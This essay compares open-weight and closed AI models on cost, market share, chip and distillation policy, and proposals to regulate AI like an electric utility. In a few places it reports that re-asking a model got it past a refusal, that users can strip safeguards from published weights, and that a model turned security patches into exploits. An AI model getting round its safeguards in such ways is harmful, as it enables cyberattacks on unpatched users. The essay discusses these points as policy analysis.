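A three-month lag can therefore leave closed developers with a sixth of the market or almost half, depending on how quickly AI becomes able to do valuable new work. If AI stopped gaining such abilities, their share would fall to zero once open-weight models caught up. Nobody has measured V. Anthropic's revenue, which for a time grew tenfold a year, suggests that V has been growing fast, but revenue also rises when customers start using abilities that models already had.

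Below the threshold, the savings can be large. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The sharp threshold is the least realistic part of the model. Many tasks can be done with varying quality, and a customer may pay more for a contract review that misses one clause in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. If failures are expensive to detect or repair, the cheaper model may cost more overall. Both effects make the lag worth more than the table implies, because customers will sometimes pay for a frontier model even when an open-weight model is adequate.

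### Uses where being first matters

Sometimes a customer needs a better model than its rivals have, so no fixed level of capability is enough. A trading firm gains nothing from software that finds the same bargains as its rivals' software a day later. Two companies suing each other are in a similar position. If everyone's models improve equally, the side with the better one keeps its advantage.

Cybersecurity works this way too, but there the lag can benefit the public. AISI describes it as time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can watch for misuse and ban offenders, and defenders can use the best models to repair their systems. Once the weights of a model with that ability are public, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again was enough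 to get it to comply.

An open-weight model that lags the frontier can still do damage if it lets an attacker break into a system before the owner updates it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its code but had not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

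Open weights also help defenders, who can run them without sending confidential data to another company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The objection is strongest for organizations with old equipment and few technical staff, which would struggle to use the extra time from a longer lag.

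AI research may be the most valuable use of a lead, because each model helps build the next in the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. Customers could then see a short lag behind the leader's released models while the gap between the laboratories' unreleased models widened.

### Who uses open-weight models, and who pays

The threshold model predicts that open-weight models will do a large amount of routine work while closed models earn most of the money. The evidence is broadly consistent with this, but it comes from people with commercial interests.

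OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, publishes data on its traffic. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. The traffic is a biased sample, since a company that only wants ChatGPT or Claude can buy it directly. Token counts also exaggerate the open models' share of spending. If an open-weight token costs a tenth as much as a closed one, open-weight models with half the tokens get only 9 percent of the spending. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that as Chinese open models grew to more than half of OpenRouter's usage, its revenue per token fell by about 60 percent.

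In May 2026 the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 percent of open-model users had them in production (in a working product), compared with 63 percent of closed-model users. Multiplying these shares shows that about 45 percent of all the developers had a closed model in production and about 40 percent had an open one.

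Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, commissioned the survey. It also counts people rather than work, so a student with a weekend project counts as much as an engineer at a bank. Among professional developers, the share of closed-model users with a model in production rose from 54 percent at small companies to 73 percent at large ones. Among open-model users, it rose only from 53 to 57 percent. SlashData blames the difficulty of deploying and maintaining open models. If so, making open models easier to run would win more customers than shortening the lag.

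Surveys of large companies show a much smaller share for open models. In a report for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that open models had 11 percent of the enterprise market, down from 19 percent a year earlier. Chinese models had 1 percent. Anthropic received 40 percent of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo based the estimates on a survey of 495 American executives and technical leaders and on public financial reports. It has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter.

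*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. More than a third preferred closed models, citing data security, fast improvement and a lack of AI staff. That share had grown steadily since March 2024. The sample wasn't random and probably overrepresented companies unusually advanced in AI.

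The survey's findings on model upgrades fit the threshold model particularly well. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers had one of its newest models in production, while many of OpenAI's kept using older models that "work well enough". Anthropic's customers often used AI for programming, where a better model can take on longer jobs. OpenAI's often used it for general chat and customer support, which older models could already handle. Open-weight developers could most easily win the customers who stayed with older models, but those customers had already built their systems around OpenAI's models.

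Both enterprise surveys predate the strong open-weight releases of summer 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the programming and agent work that made Anthropic rich. They also report that by August Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service was processing at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had surely grown by August, so the comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size. A new, independent survey of company spending would be more useful than another token count.

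### Why developers publish weights

Someone has to keep paying to train models that anyone can copy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when openness is a profitable business strategy. In its model, a developer sells its AI to a company that builds an application on it. The more open the AI is, the less the company spends adapting it, so the company uses it more and pays more in fees. When a rival developer enters, the material the first developer published makes the rival's AI easier to adapt too, but the company's experience with the first AI gives it a reason to stay.

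Let η be the level of openness, Q the amount the company uses the AI in the first period, and k how much it learns from each unit of use. When the two developers charge the same fee in the second period, the company stays if

k × Q ≥ η.

The developer starts by choosing a high or a low fee. Xu and colleagues find that it has three strategies worth considering, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The values from one of their illustrations, with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5, give these results.

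| Learning (k) | Most profitable strategy | Fee | Openness | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Switches to the rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays |

When customers learn little, the developer can't keep them even by publishing less, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. When they learn more, they become valuable enough that the developer publishes less to keep them. When they learn more still, a low fee attracts so much use that customers stay even though the developer publishes a lot. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness could backfire by removing the developer's reason to charge a low fee.

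The model only partly applies to published weights. It assumes customers pay the developer no matter how open the AI is, but anyone with the weights can use a cheaper host or run them privately. It also assumes the competing models are about equally capable. Alibaba is the closest real case, since it publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its own cloud. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen. Amazon presumably hopes Ergo will bring business to its cloud in the same way.

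A developer that is behind also loses little revenue by publishing its model if customers who want the best one will buy from someone else, and publishing can attract users and researchers. The loss grows as the developer approaches the frontier. OpenAI has published two gpt-oss models but sells its flagships only as a service. Alibaba likewise kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing other models in the series.

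Meta has changed its policy twice. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without them. In August it went back to publishing some models, as Zuckerberg's manifesto promised. Tully and colleagues think the enterprise share of open models fell partly because Meta released no major Llama models after April 2025. Customers kept their existing Llama models but had no successor to move to.

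### Chips and distillation

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so American policy could lengthen the lag. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

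Suppose Moonshot now publishes a major model every six months, each 64 days behind the frontier on release. If it were the only open-weight developer, the average lag would be about 155 days. With a year between releases, the average would rise to about 247 days, even if each model were still only 64 days behind on release. Other developers' releases would shorten the lag somewhat, but the Chinese developers may face the same shortage. The estimate comes from people with an interest in portraying the rule as harmful, and Moonshot may find other chips.

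The other dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

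If the official is right, open-weight models will always be behind, because their developers have to wait for a stronger model to learn from. Closed developers could then lengthen the lag by detecting suspicious customers or delaying releases. If Chinese developers are succeeding mainly through their own skill, these measures would have much less effect on the lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* favors the second explanation for Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and has been working on the GLM models since 2021.

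Cloutier and colleagues think both matter. In their account, a closed developer makes a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up, which distillation helps them do faster. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that open models matched the first closed model of each period in half the time it took in the period before. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the first closed model of a period is easier to match than the current leader. But the cycle of breakthrough and catch-up helps explain why the lag can shrink for months and then suddenly grow.

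The chip rule and the dispute over distillation will provide better evidence. If the lag stays near three months after Chinese developers lose access to both foreign chips and American models' outputs, their own research must account for most of their progress. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which loss caused it, because both restrictions are tightening at about the same time.

### Do open weights end the dominance of model companies?

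*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argues that open models have already reached frontier performance and that DeepSeek-R1 showed how cheaply a company could build one. Grogan reasons that if expensive training gives no lasting advantage, competition will push the price of AI toward the cost of running it, and OpenAI and Anthropic will be unable to recover what they spend. He expects the profits to go to companies with private data, applications built into their customers' work, and a record of reliability.

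His evidence about cost is weak. He compares R1's reported training cost of less than $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The $6 million is about what it would cost to rent chips for the final run of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, so it leaves out the research behind both. R1 also matched a four-month-old closed model, while Amodei was predicting the cost of future models.

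Events since March are also evidence against Grogan's view. By his own figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion in August 2026, a sevenfold increase in eight months, during which open-weight models improved rapidly. Customers who thought the models were interchangeable would not have paid Anthropic so much more. Under the threshold model, Grogan can be right that open models suit most tasks and still be wrong about revenue, because the remaining tasks may be worth nearly as much as all the others.

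Investors started to worry about Grogan's scenario only later. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026. It described Kimi K3's release in July as the first major crack in the case for these investments. Mozilla put September's best open model only three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60 percent of the price. If progress at the frontier slows, Grogan's prediction could still come true a few years late.

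The idea that profits will move to applications has some support. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, compared with $12.5 billion on direct access to models. But their list of leading applications includes ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, so some of the $19 billion goes to model companies. Other application companies spend part of their revenue on models.

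Grogan compares model companies to early electric utilities, which earned a modest, regulated margin while the businesses that used their electricity made fortunes. Those utilities still stayed privately owned and kept their territories. He also expects the hyperscalers to retain customers better than the model companies, because moving large amounts of data between clouds is slow and expensive. If he is right, falling profits at OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Amazon, Google and Microsoft owning most of the machines that run everyone's copies of the models.

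## Regulation: controlling a monopoly instead of dividing its ownership

Some Americans gained a share in their own electricity supply through towns, cooperatives and solar panels, but most bought power from a private company with a local monopoly. A state commission approved the company's prices, and the company had to serve anyone in its area who would pay them. This controlled the monopoly without changing who owned it, and several of Sam Altman's critics now want something similar for AI.

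### Insull's bargain

The electric industry did much to design its own regulation. In 1898 Samuel Insull, then president of the industry's trade association, told its members that competition frightened investors and made capital expensive. He proposed giving one company the exclusive right to supply each area and having the state limit its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit. Under his plan, the public could still buy the company out, but only at fair value. According to Cudahy and Henderson in *From Insull to Enron*, few members agreed.

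Chicago's politics help explain why Insull wanted a regulator outside the city. Illinois normally limited a utility's franchise to 20 years, so companies struggled to sell long-term bonds, and city politicians could demand money for a renewal. A short-lived state law then allowed 50-year franchises. Politicians asked Insull what he would pay to keep out a competitor, and when he refused, the council granted a 50-year franchise to a shell company called Commonwealth Electric. The politicians then learned that Insull held exclusive rights to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment. Without that equipment, the shell company could not supply electricity, and Insull bought it for $50,000.

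Other executives came to support state regulation as towns built their own plants. The number of municipal systems grew from 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 in 1906, and in 1907 the trade association endorsed state commissions. Insull wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" to keep towns from taking over, according to Phenomenal World.

Massachusetts created a commission in 1887. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin followed in 1907, and 29 more states between 1910 and 1920, according to Troesken (2006), in *Regime Change and Corruption*. Troesken lists only 35 states by 1920, so the usual count of 45 states with some oversight by 1914 must include commissions with no power over electric companies.

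### How a commission sets a price

Under rate-of-return regulation, the commission works out how much money the company needs in a year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate base × rate of return)

The rate base is what the company has invested in plants and wires, minus past depreciation. Suppose it is $1 billion, half borrowed at 5 percent and half raised from shareholders. Commissions now allow shareholders a return of around 9.7 percent, according to Phenomenal World.

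| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Operating costs, including fuel and taxes | $200 million |
| Depreciation | $40 million |
| Interest on $500 million of debt | $25 million |
| Return on $500 million of shareholders' money | $48.5 million |
| Allowed revenue | $313.5 million |

If the company expects to sell 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours, its average price is 12.5 cents. Phenomenal World calls the shareholders' return guaranteed, which slightly overstates their security. If the company sells less than expected or lets its costs rise, its shareholders earn less until the commission next sets prices.

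The Supreme Court requires a regulated utility's return to match what investors could earn in other businesses with similar risks. Critics think commissions set the return too high, because few other businesses have customers who can't leave.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described another problem in 1962. A regulated company gains by building as long as its allowed return is higher than its shareholders need. Suppose the company in the example can repair an old substation for $5 million a year, or build a new one for $100 million that will last 40 years. Customers would pay for the repairs, and shareholders would earn nothing from them. The new substation would cost customers $9.85 million in its first year, of which $4.85 million would go to shareholders. A commission can refuse to count wasteful spending, but its staff know less about the substation than the company's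 engineers do.

Publicly owned utilities charged households less than private ones in every year from 2000 to 2024, and the gap has widened since 2020. Private utilities' incentive to overbuild may be part of the reason, though public utilities also borrow tax-free and have first claim on cheap federal power.

### Did regulation answer monopoly or protect it?

Cities had already tried simpler controls, and Troesken shows how they failed. Cleveland's 1867 franchise for a gas company set a maximum price of $3 per thousand cubic feet. Within a few years, falling costs had led the company to charge only $2, so the ceiling had no effect. Competition worked better, but not for long. In the late 1880s, rival gas companies on Chicago's west side drove the price from $2.25 down to $1. They soon merged and raised prices by 25 percent. Troesken found the same pattern in Atlanta, Baltimore, Buffalo and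 other cities. On this evidence, state commissions look like a reasonable response to a real problem.

Other economists have found less evidence that customers benefited. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and could not detect an effect on electricity prices. In 1978, Gregg Jarrell found that the first states to adopt commissions had been the ones where companies charged and earned relatively little, and that prices there rose afterwards. If legislators had mainly wanted to restrain monopolies, the states with the highest prices should have acted first.

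In a third account, John Neufeld, who also explained the demand charge as a way to compete against isolated plants, argues that states adopted commissions to end corruption in city regulation. A company can't move its power plant and wires to another city, so once it has built them, it will keep operating at almost any price that covers its fuel. A city council can exploit this by threatening to cut the company's rates, which gives the company a strong reason to bribe the council. The Commonwealth Electric affair fits this account well. If Neufeld is right, the same rule could both help customers, by making capital cheaper, and protect the company from towns that wanted to replace it.

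Troesken thinks every arrangement for owning or regulating utilities grows more corrupt until voters replace it with another. Politicians can give jobs at municipal plants to their supporters, city councils can extort money from private companies, and companies can befriend state regulators. Corruption in Illinois was far advanced by 1926, when Insull secretly gave $125,000 in cash to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the commission that regulated Insull's companies. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him.

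Regulation only partly protected private companies from public ownership, since towns kept founding electric systems until the early 1920s. But it gave voters another way to deal with high prices, and it made private companies a safer investment just as they were beginning to buy up small systems.

### How $1 million could control $512 million

Private owners soon found ways around the commissions. Courts treated a holding company as an investor rather than a utility, so a state could regulate the local electric company but not its parent. In 1927 the Supreme Court also barred states from regulating wholesale power sales across state lines.

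Holding companies could then take profits that the commissions couldn't see. Suppose a holding company charged its subsidiary $5 million for engineering advice worth $2 million. The commission would count the $5 million as an operating cost, customers would pay it, and the extra $3 million would not count toward the limit on the subsidiary's return.

Stacking holding companies let a small investor control a large system. For example, each company in the stack might raise half its money from bonds, a quarter from preferred stock (which pays a fixed dividend and usually has no vote), and a quarter from voting stock. An investor could then control it with half of the voting stock plus one share.

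| Company | Total investment | Voting stock | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local electric companies | $512 million | $128 million | $64 million |
| First holding company | $64 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| Second holding company | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |

The first holding company spends all its money buying control of the electric companies, and the second spends all its money buying control of the first. An investor who puts $1 million into the second therefore controls $512 million of plants and wires.

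The arrangement also magnified profits and losses. If the electric companies earn 6 percent on their total investment, and every company in the stack pays 5 percent on its bonds and 6 percent on its preferred stock, then the voting stock earns 8 percent at the bottom, 16 percent in the middle and 48 percent at the top. But if the electric companies' earnings fall by a quarter, the first holding company receives only $1.28 million but owes its bondholders $1.6 million.

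Insull directly controlled over $500 million of investment with less than $30 million, a ratio of about 17 to one. That ratio was much less extreme than the one in the example, though estimates of his wealth vary widely. By the late 1920s, the 16 largest holding company groups controlled more than 75 percent of American generation.

Holding companies grew partly through financial trickery, but they also helped the utilities they controlled. Cudahy and Henderson cite the economist James Bonbright, who credited the companies with raising cheaper capital, planning networks around engineering instead of town boundaries, and sharing skilled engineers among many small utilities. Bonbright thought their reckless finance had roughly cancelled out these benefits.

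Insull also sold shares to his customers, partly so that voters would have a stake in his companies. The number of Illinois residents who held utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. Most of the stock was non-voting, so these customers, like Anthropic's public shareholders, received a share of the profits but very little control.

### The 1935 "death sentence"

Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932. The public eventually lost $638 million, or 24 percent of what it had held in his securities. Almost all of the loss was in the holding companies, not in the local utilities they controlled. Juries acquitted Insull of every criminal charge.

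Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which put the holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The section that opponents called the "death sentence" generally limited each group to one connected regional system. A companion law gave a federal commission the power over interstate wholesale prices that the Supreme Court had denied the states. The Securities and Exchange Commission broke three groups, which had controlled about half of the country's generation, into some 45 regional, state and local utilities.

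The act broke up control without giving it to customers or towns. Private companies still generated about four-fifths of American electricity in 1950. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

### Which parts of AI resemble a utility?

In July 2025, *Jacobin* called for utility regulation of AI in *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, and the idea has since become common. In a more detailed guide published in October 2026, Sitaraman explains that American law never had a strict test for a public utility. Courts and legislators compared a business with those they already regulated, which at various times included blacksmiths, wharves and slaughterhouses.

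He finds that such businesses tend to share three features. Other businesses depend on what they supply as an input. They sell services, which buyers can't resell, rather than goods. And something limits competition: one or a few firms may be able to serve everyone most cheaply, the service may become more valuable as more people join, customers may find it hard to switch, or rival suppliers may need to connect to one another.

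Regulators can also do more than set prices. They can require a company to serve everyone on equal terms, make rival networks connect, or stop a company from competing with the customers who depend on it. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't favor their own coal over a competitor's.

AI's layers share these features to very different degrees.

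| Layer | Resemblance to a utility | Most suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Moderate: buyers can resell them, but Nvidia makes most of them | Equal treatment of buyers |
| Cloud computing | Strong: many businesses depend on a few suppliers | Equal treatment, and separation from model development |
| Closed models | Partial: a service that many businesses depend on, but with several rival suppliers | Equal treatment, and notice before cutting off a customer |
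| Open weights | Weak: anyone can copy them | None for price |
| Applications | Weak: many sellers | None |

The case is strongest for cloud computing, where five companies own about 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Equal treatment would protect a small developer from losing access to chips to a larger customer or the cloud company's own laboratory. Goodman's proposals for cloud companies are similar. Separation would go further and make Amazon and Google choose between renting out chips and developing frontier models. It is the only tool in the table that would directly change ownership, although the new owners would probably be other private companies.

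### AI changes faster than a rate case

A commission often takes most of a year to set electricity prices. OpenAI's earlier 92 percent cut in the cost of generating text averaged about 78 percent a year. At that rate, any fixed ceiling on AI prices would soon be as useless as Cleveland's $3 gas price.

Rate-of-return regulation would have worse effects. A developer guaranteed a return on its investment would have reason to buy too many chips, as Averch and Johnson's utility had reason to build too many substations. The regulator would also have to decide whether customers should pay for a training run that produced a poor model.

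An equal-treatment rule would suit AI better than a falling price cap because the regulator wouldn't need to know the right price. It would only have to check whether similar customers get similar terms, although companies will argue about which customers are similar. Britain used a falling price cap when it sold its telephone company in 1984. The regulator limited yearly increases in the company's main prices to 3 percentage points below inflation and let it keep any further savings. For AI, a regulator would have to guess the right number, because prices can fall by half in one year and three-quarters in the next.

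### Several firms already compete

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers compete for the same customers, and no electric company had so many rivals on one street. Supporters of utility regulation can point out that Chicago's gas companies also competed fiercely until they merged. But Troesken's figures suggest that customers kept most of the savings from that competition. If the merged company raised its price by 25 percent from $1, customers still paid about $1.25, compared with $2.25 before the price war.

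Utility law has also covered industries with many competitors, including airlines and trucking, where regulators kept new companies out and prices high. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, prices fell. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-ranked AI models within 17 months of its founding. If the federal government had licensed frontier developers in 2023, xAI might first have had to persuade a regulator that the country needed another one. Rules on equal treatment don't carry this risk unless the regulator also controls who may enter the market.

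### Who would capture the regulator?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, warned in July 2026 against controls driven by "companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Insull's gift to Frank Smith shows that regulatory capture is a real danger. Sitaraman replies that a rule can benefit both the regulated business and the public, because a reliable electricity supply at fair prices also encourages other companies to invest.

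Troesken's work suggests that every arrangement breeds some kind of corruption. If so, the risk of capture alone does not justify leaving AI companies unregulated, because they can lobby and make political donations even without a regulator. That risk is still a reason to choose rules that outsiders can check, such as published prices, and to expect to replace them eventually.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle to regulation. Cudahy and Henderson argue that officials seldom restrain an industry during a boom, because nobody wants the blame for ending the boom. Congress broke up the electric holding companies only after investors had lost their money.

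### Permission to publish weights

Distributed ownership needs legal permission as well as affordable machines. States had to let towns supply power, cooperatives needed new laws, and small generators gained little until Congress made utilities buy their power. Likewise, distributed ownership of AI requires that developers be free to publish weights and that other people be free to run them.

The main argument for limiting that freedom is safety, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. A developer can't monitor how people use published weights or withdraw them. Users can also often remove the safeguards easily, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A closed developer that discovers its model helps people make weapons can block those requests the same day, but a developer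 that has published the weights can't, so testing can prevent the harm only if it happens before release. Because anyone can copy the weights, one careless developer could cause that harm even if all the others are careful.

Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights. His second is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks attackers could have a strong advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

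An open letter that Microsoft published the same month, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), made the opposing case. More than 200 companies and organizations signed it. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outside researchers find flaws a single company would miss, and that closed models can also leak or fail. They also say that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

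Amodei agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control, but thinks attackers may gain more than defenders. Which side gains more probably differs by field. Software companies can use the same models as attackers to find a flaw, and can repair it in days. Nobody can repair human immune systems that quickly, so the letter's comparison with open-source software is much less reassuring for biology.

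Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing and earn more when people run open models. Anthropic sells only closed models. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

### The American debate over a ban

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. The order's testing section cannot be used to require a licence to develop or publish a model, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

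Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model beat leading American ones in some blind programming tests at about 40 percent lower cost. Within days, parts of the administration revived plans to restrict Chinese models, as Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One option was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

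OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open weights at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Researchers worried instead about losing access to open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said losing the Chinese ones would be a big problem for research. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter a few days after it appeared, but Anthropic did not.

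Amodei opposes a ban because it would stop law-abiding American businesses, but not criminals, from using the models. He would restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick, in his full title, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. This is unfair to the testing proposal, which exempts weaker models and applies to closed ones too.

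But the same test could still favor closed models. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its developer filters users' requests, while an open model with the same knowledge could fail because users can remove the filter. If so, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models, unless developers learned to publish them without the dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research that might help with this. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* also proposes making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests, which would raise the same problem.

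In August, officials told AI companies that the voluntary tests exempted open-weight models for now but might later cover them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The government's framework for the tests states that it does not restrict open models after release, and officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately, according to Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 2 December, Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying to keep open weights available.

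### What a ban would do to ownership

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a complete ban as nearly impossible to enforce, since people can keep and share the model files. A hobbyist might ignore a ban, but a bank, a hospital, or an American company that hosts models for others would not. The ban would therefore mainly affect the large organizations most likely to run their own models.

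Those organizations would have to use American open-weight models, which would lengthen their lag behind the frontier from about three months to six. In the earlier threshold model, if the value of the tasks AI can do triples every year, the longer lag would raise the share of that value that requires a closed model from 24 to 42 percent.

China was considering export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). These could limit access more than an American ban because they could stop Chinese developers from publishing their next model. Under an American ban, the rest of the world could still use it.

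### Fires, reactors and blackouts

A small generator could electrocute its operator or burn down a building, but the damage rarely spread far. An inspector could shut it down, and its owner couldn't copy it and distribute the copies. Governments and insurers made small generators safer with rules about wiring and equipment, and didn't need to limit who could own them. Electricity's history is therefore little evidence that it would be safe to publish an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic.

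Nuclear power is a closer match, because an accident or stolen fuel can harm people far away. The federal government kept reactors to itself until 1954 and has since allowed private ownership only under licence. But each reactor is expensive and stays in one place, so the government can find and inspect it far more easily than copies of a file.

Large, connected electric systems also had widespread failures. In November 1965, a faulty setting on one relay near Niagara Falls started a blackout that cut off about 30 million people in the United States and Canada, though buildings with their own generators still had power.
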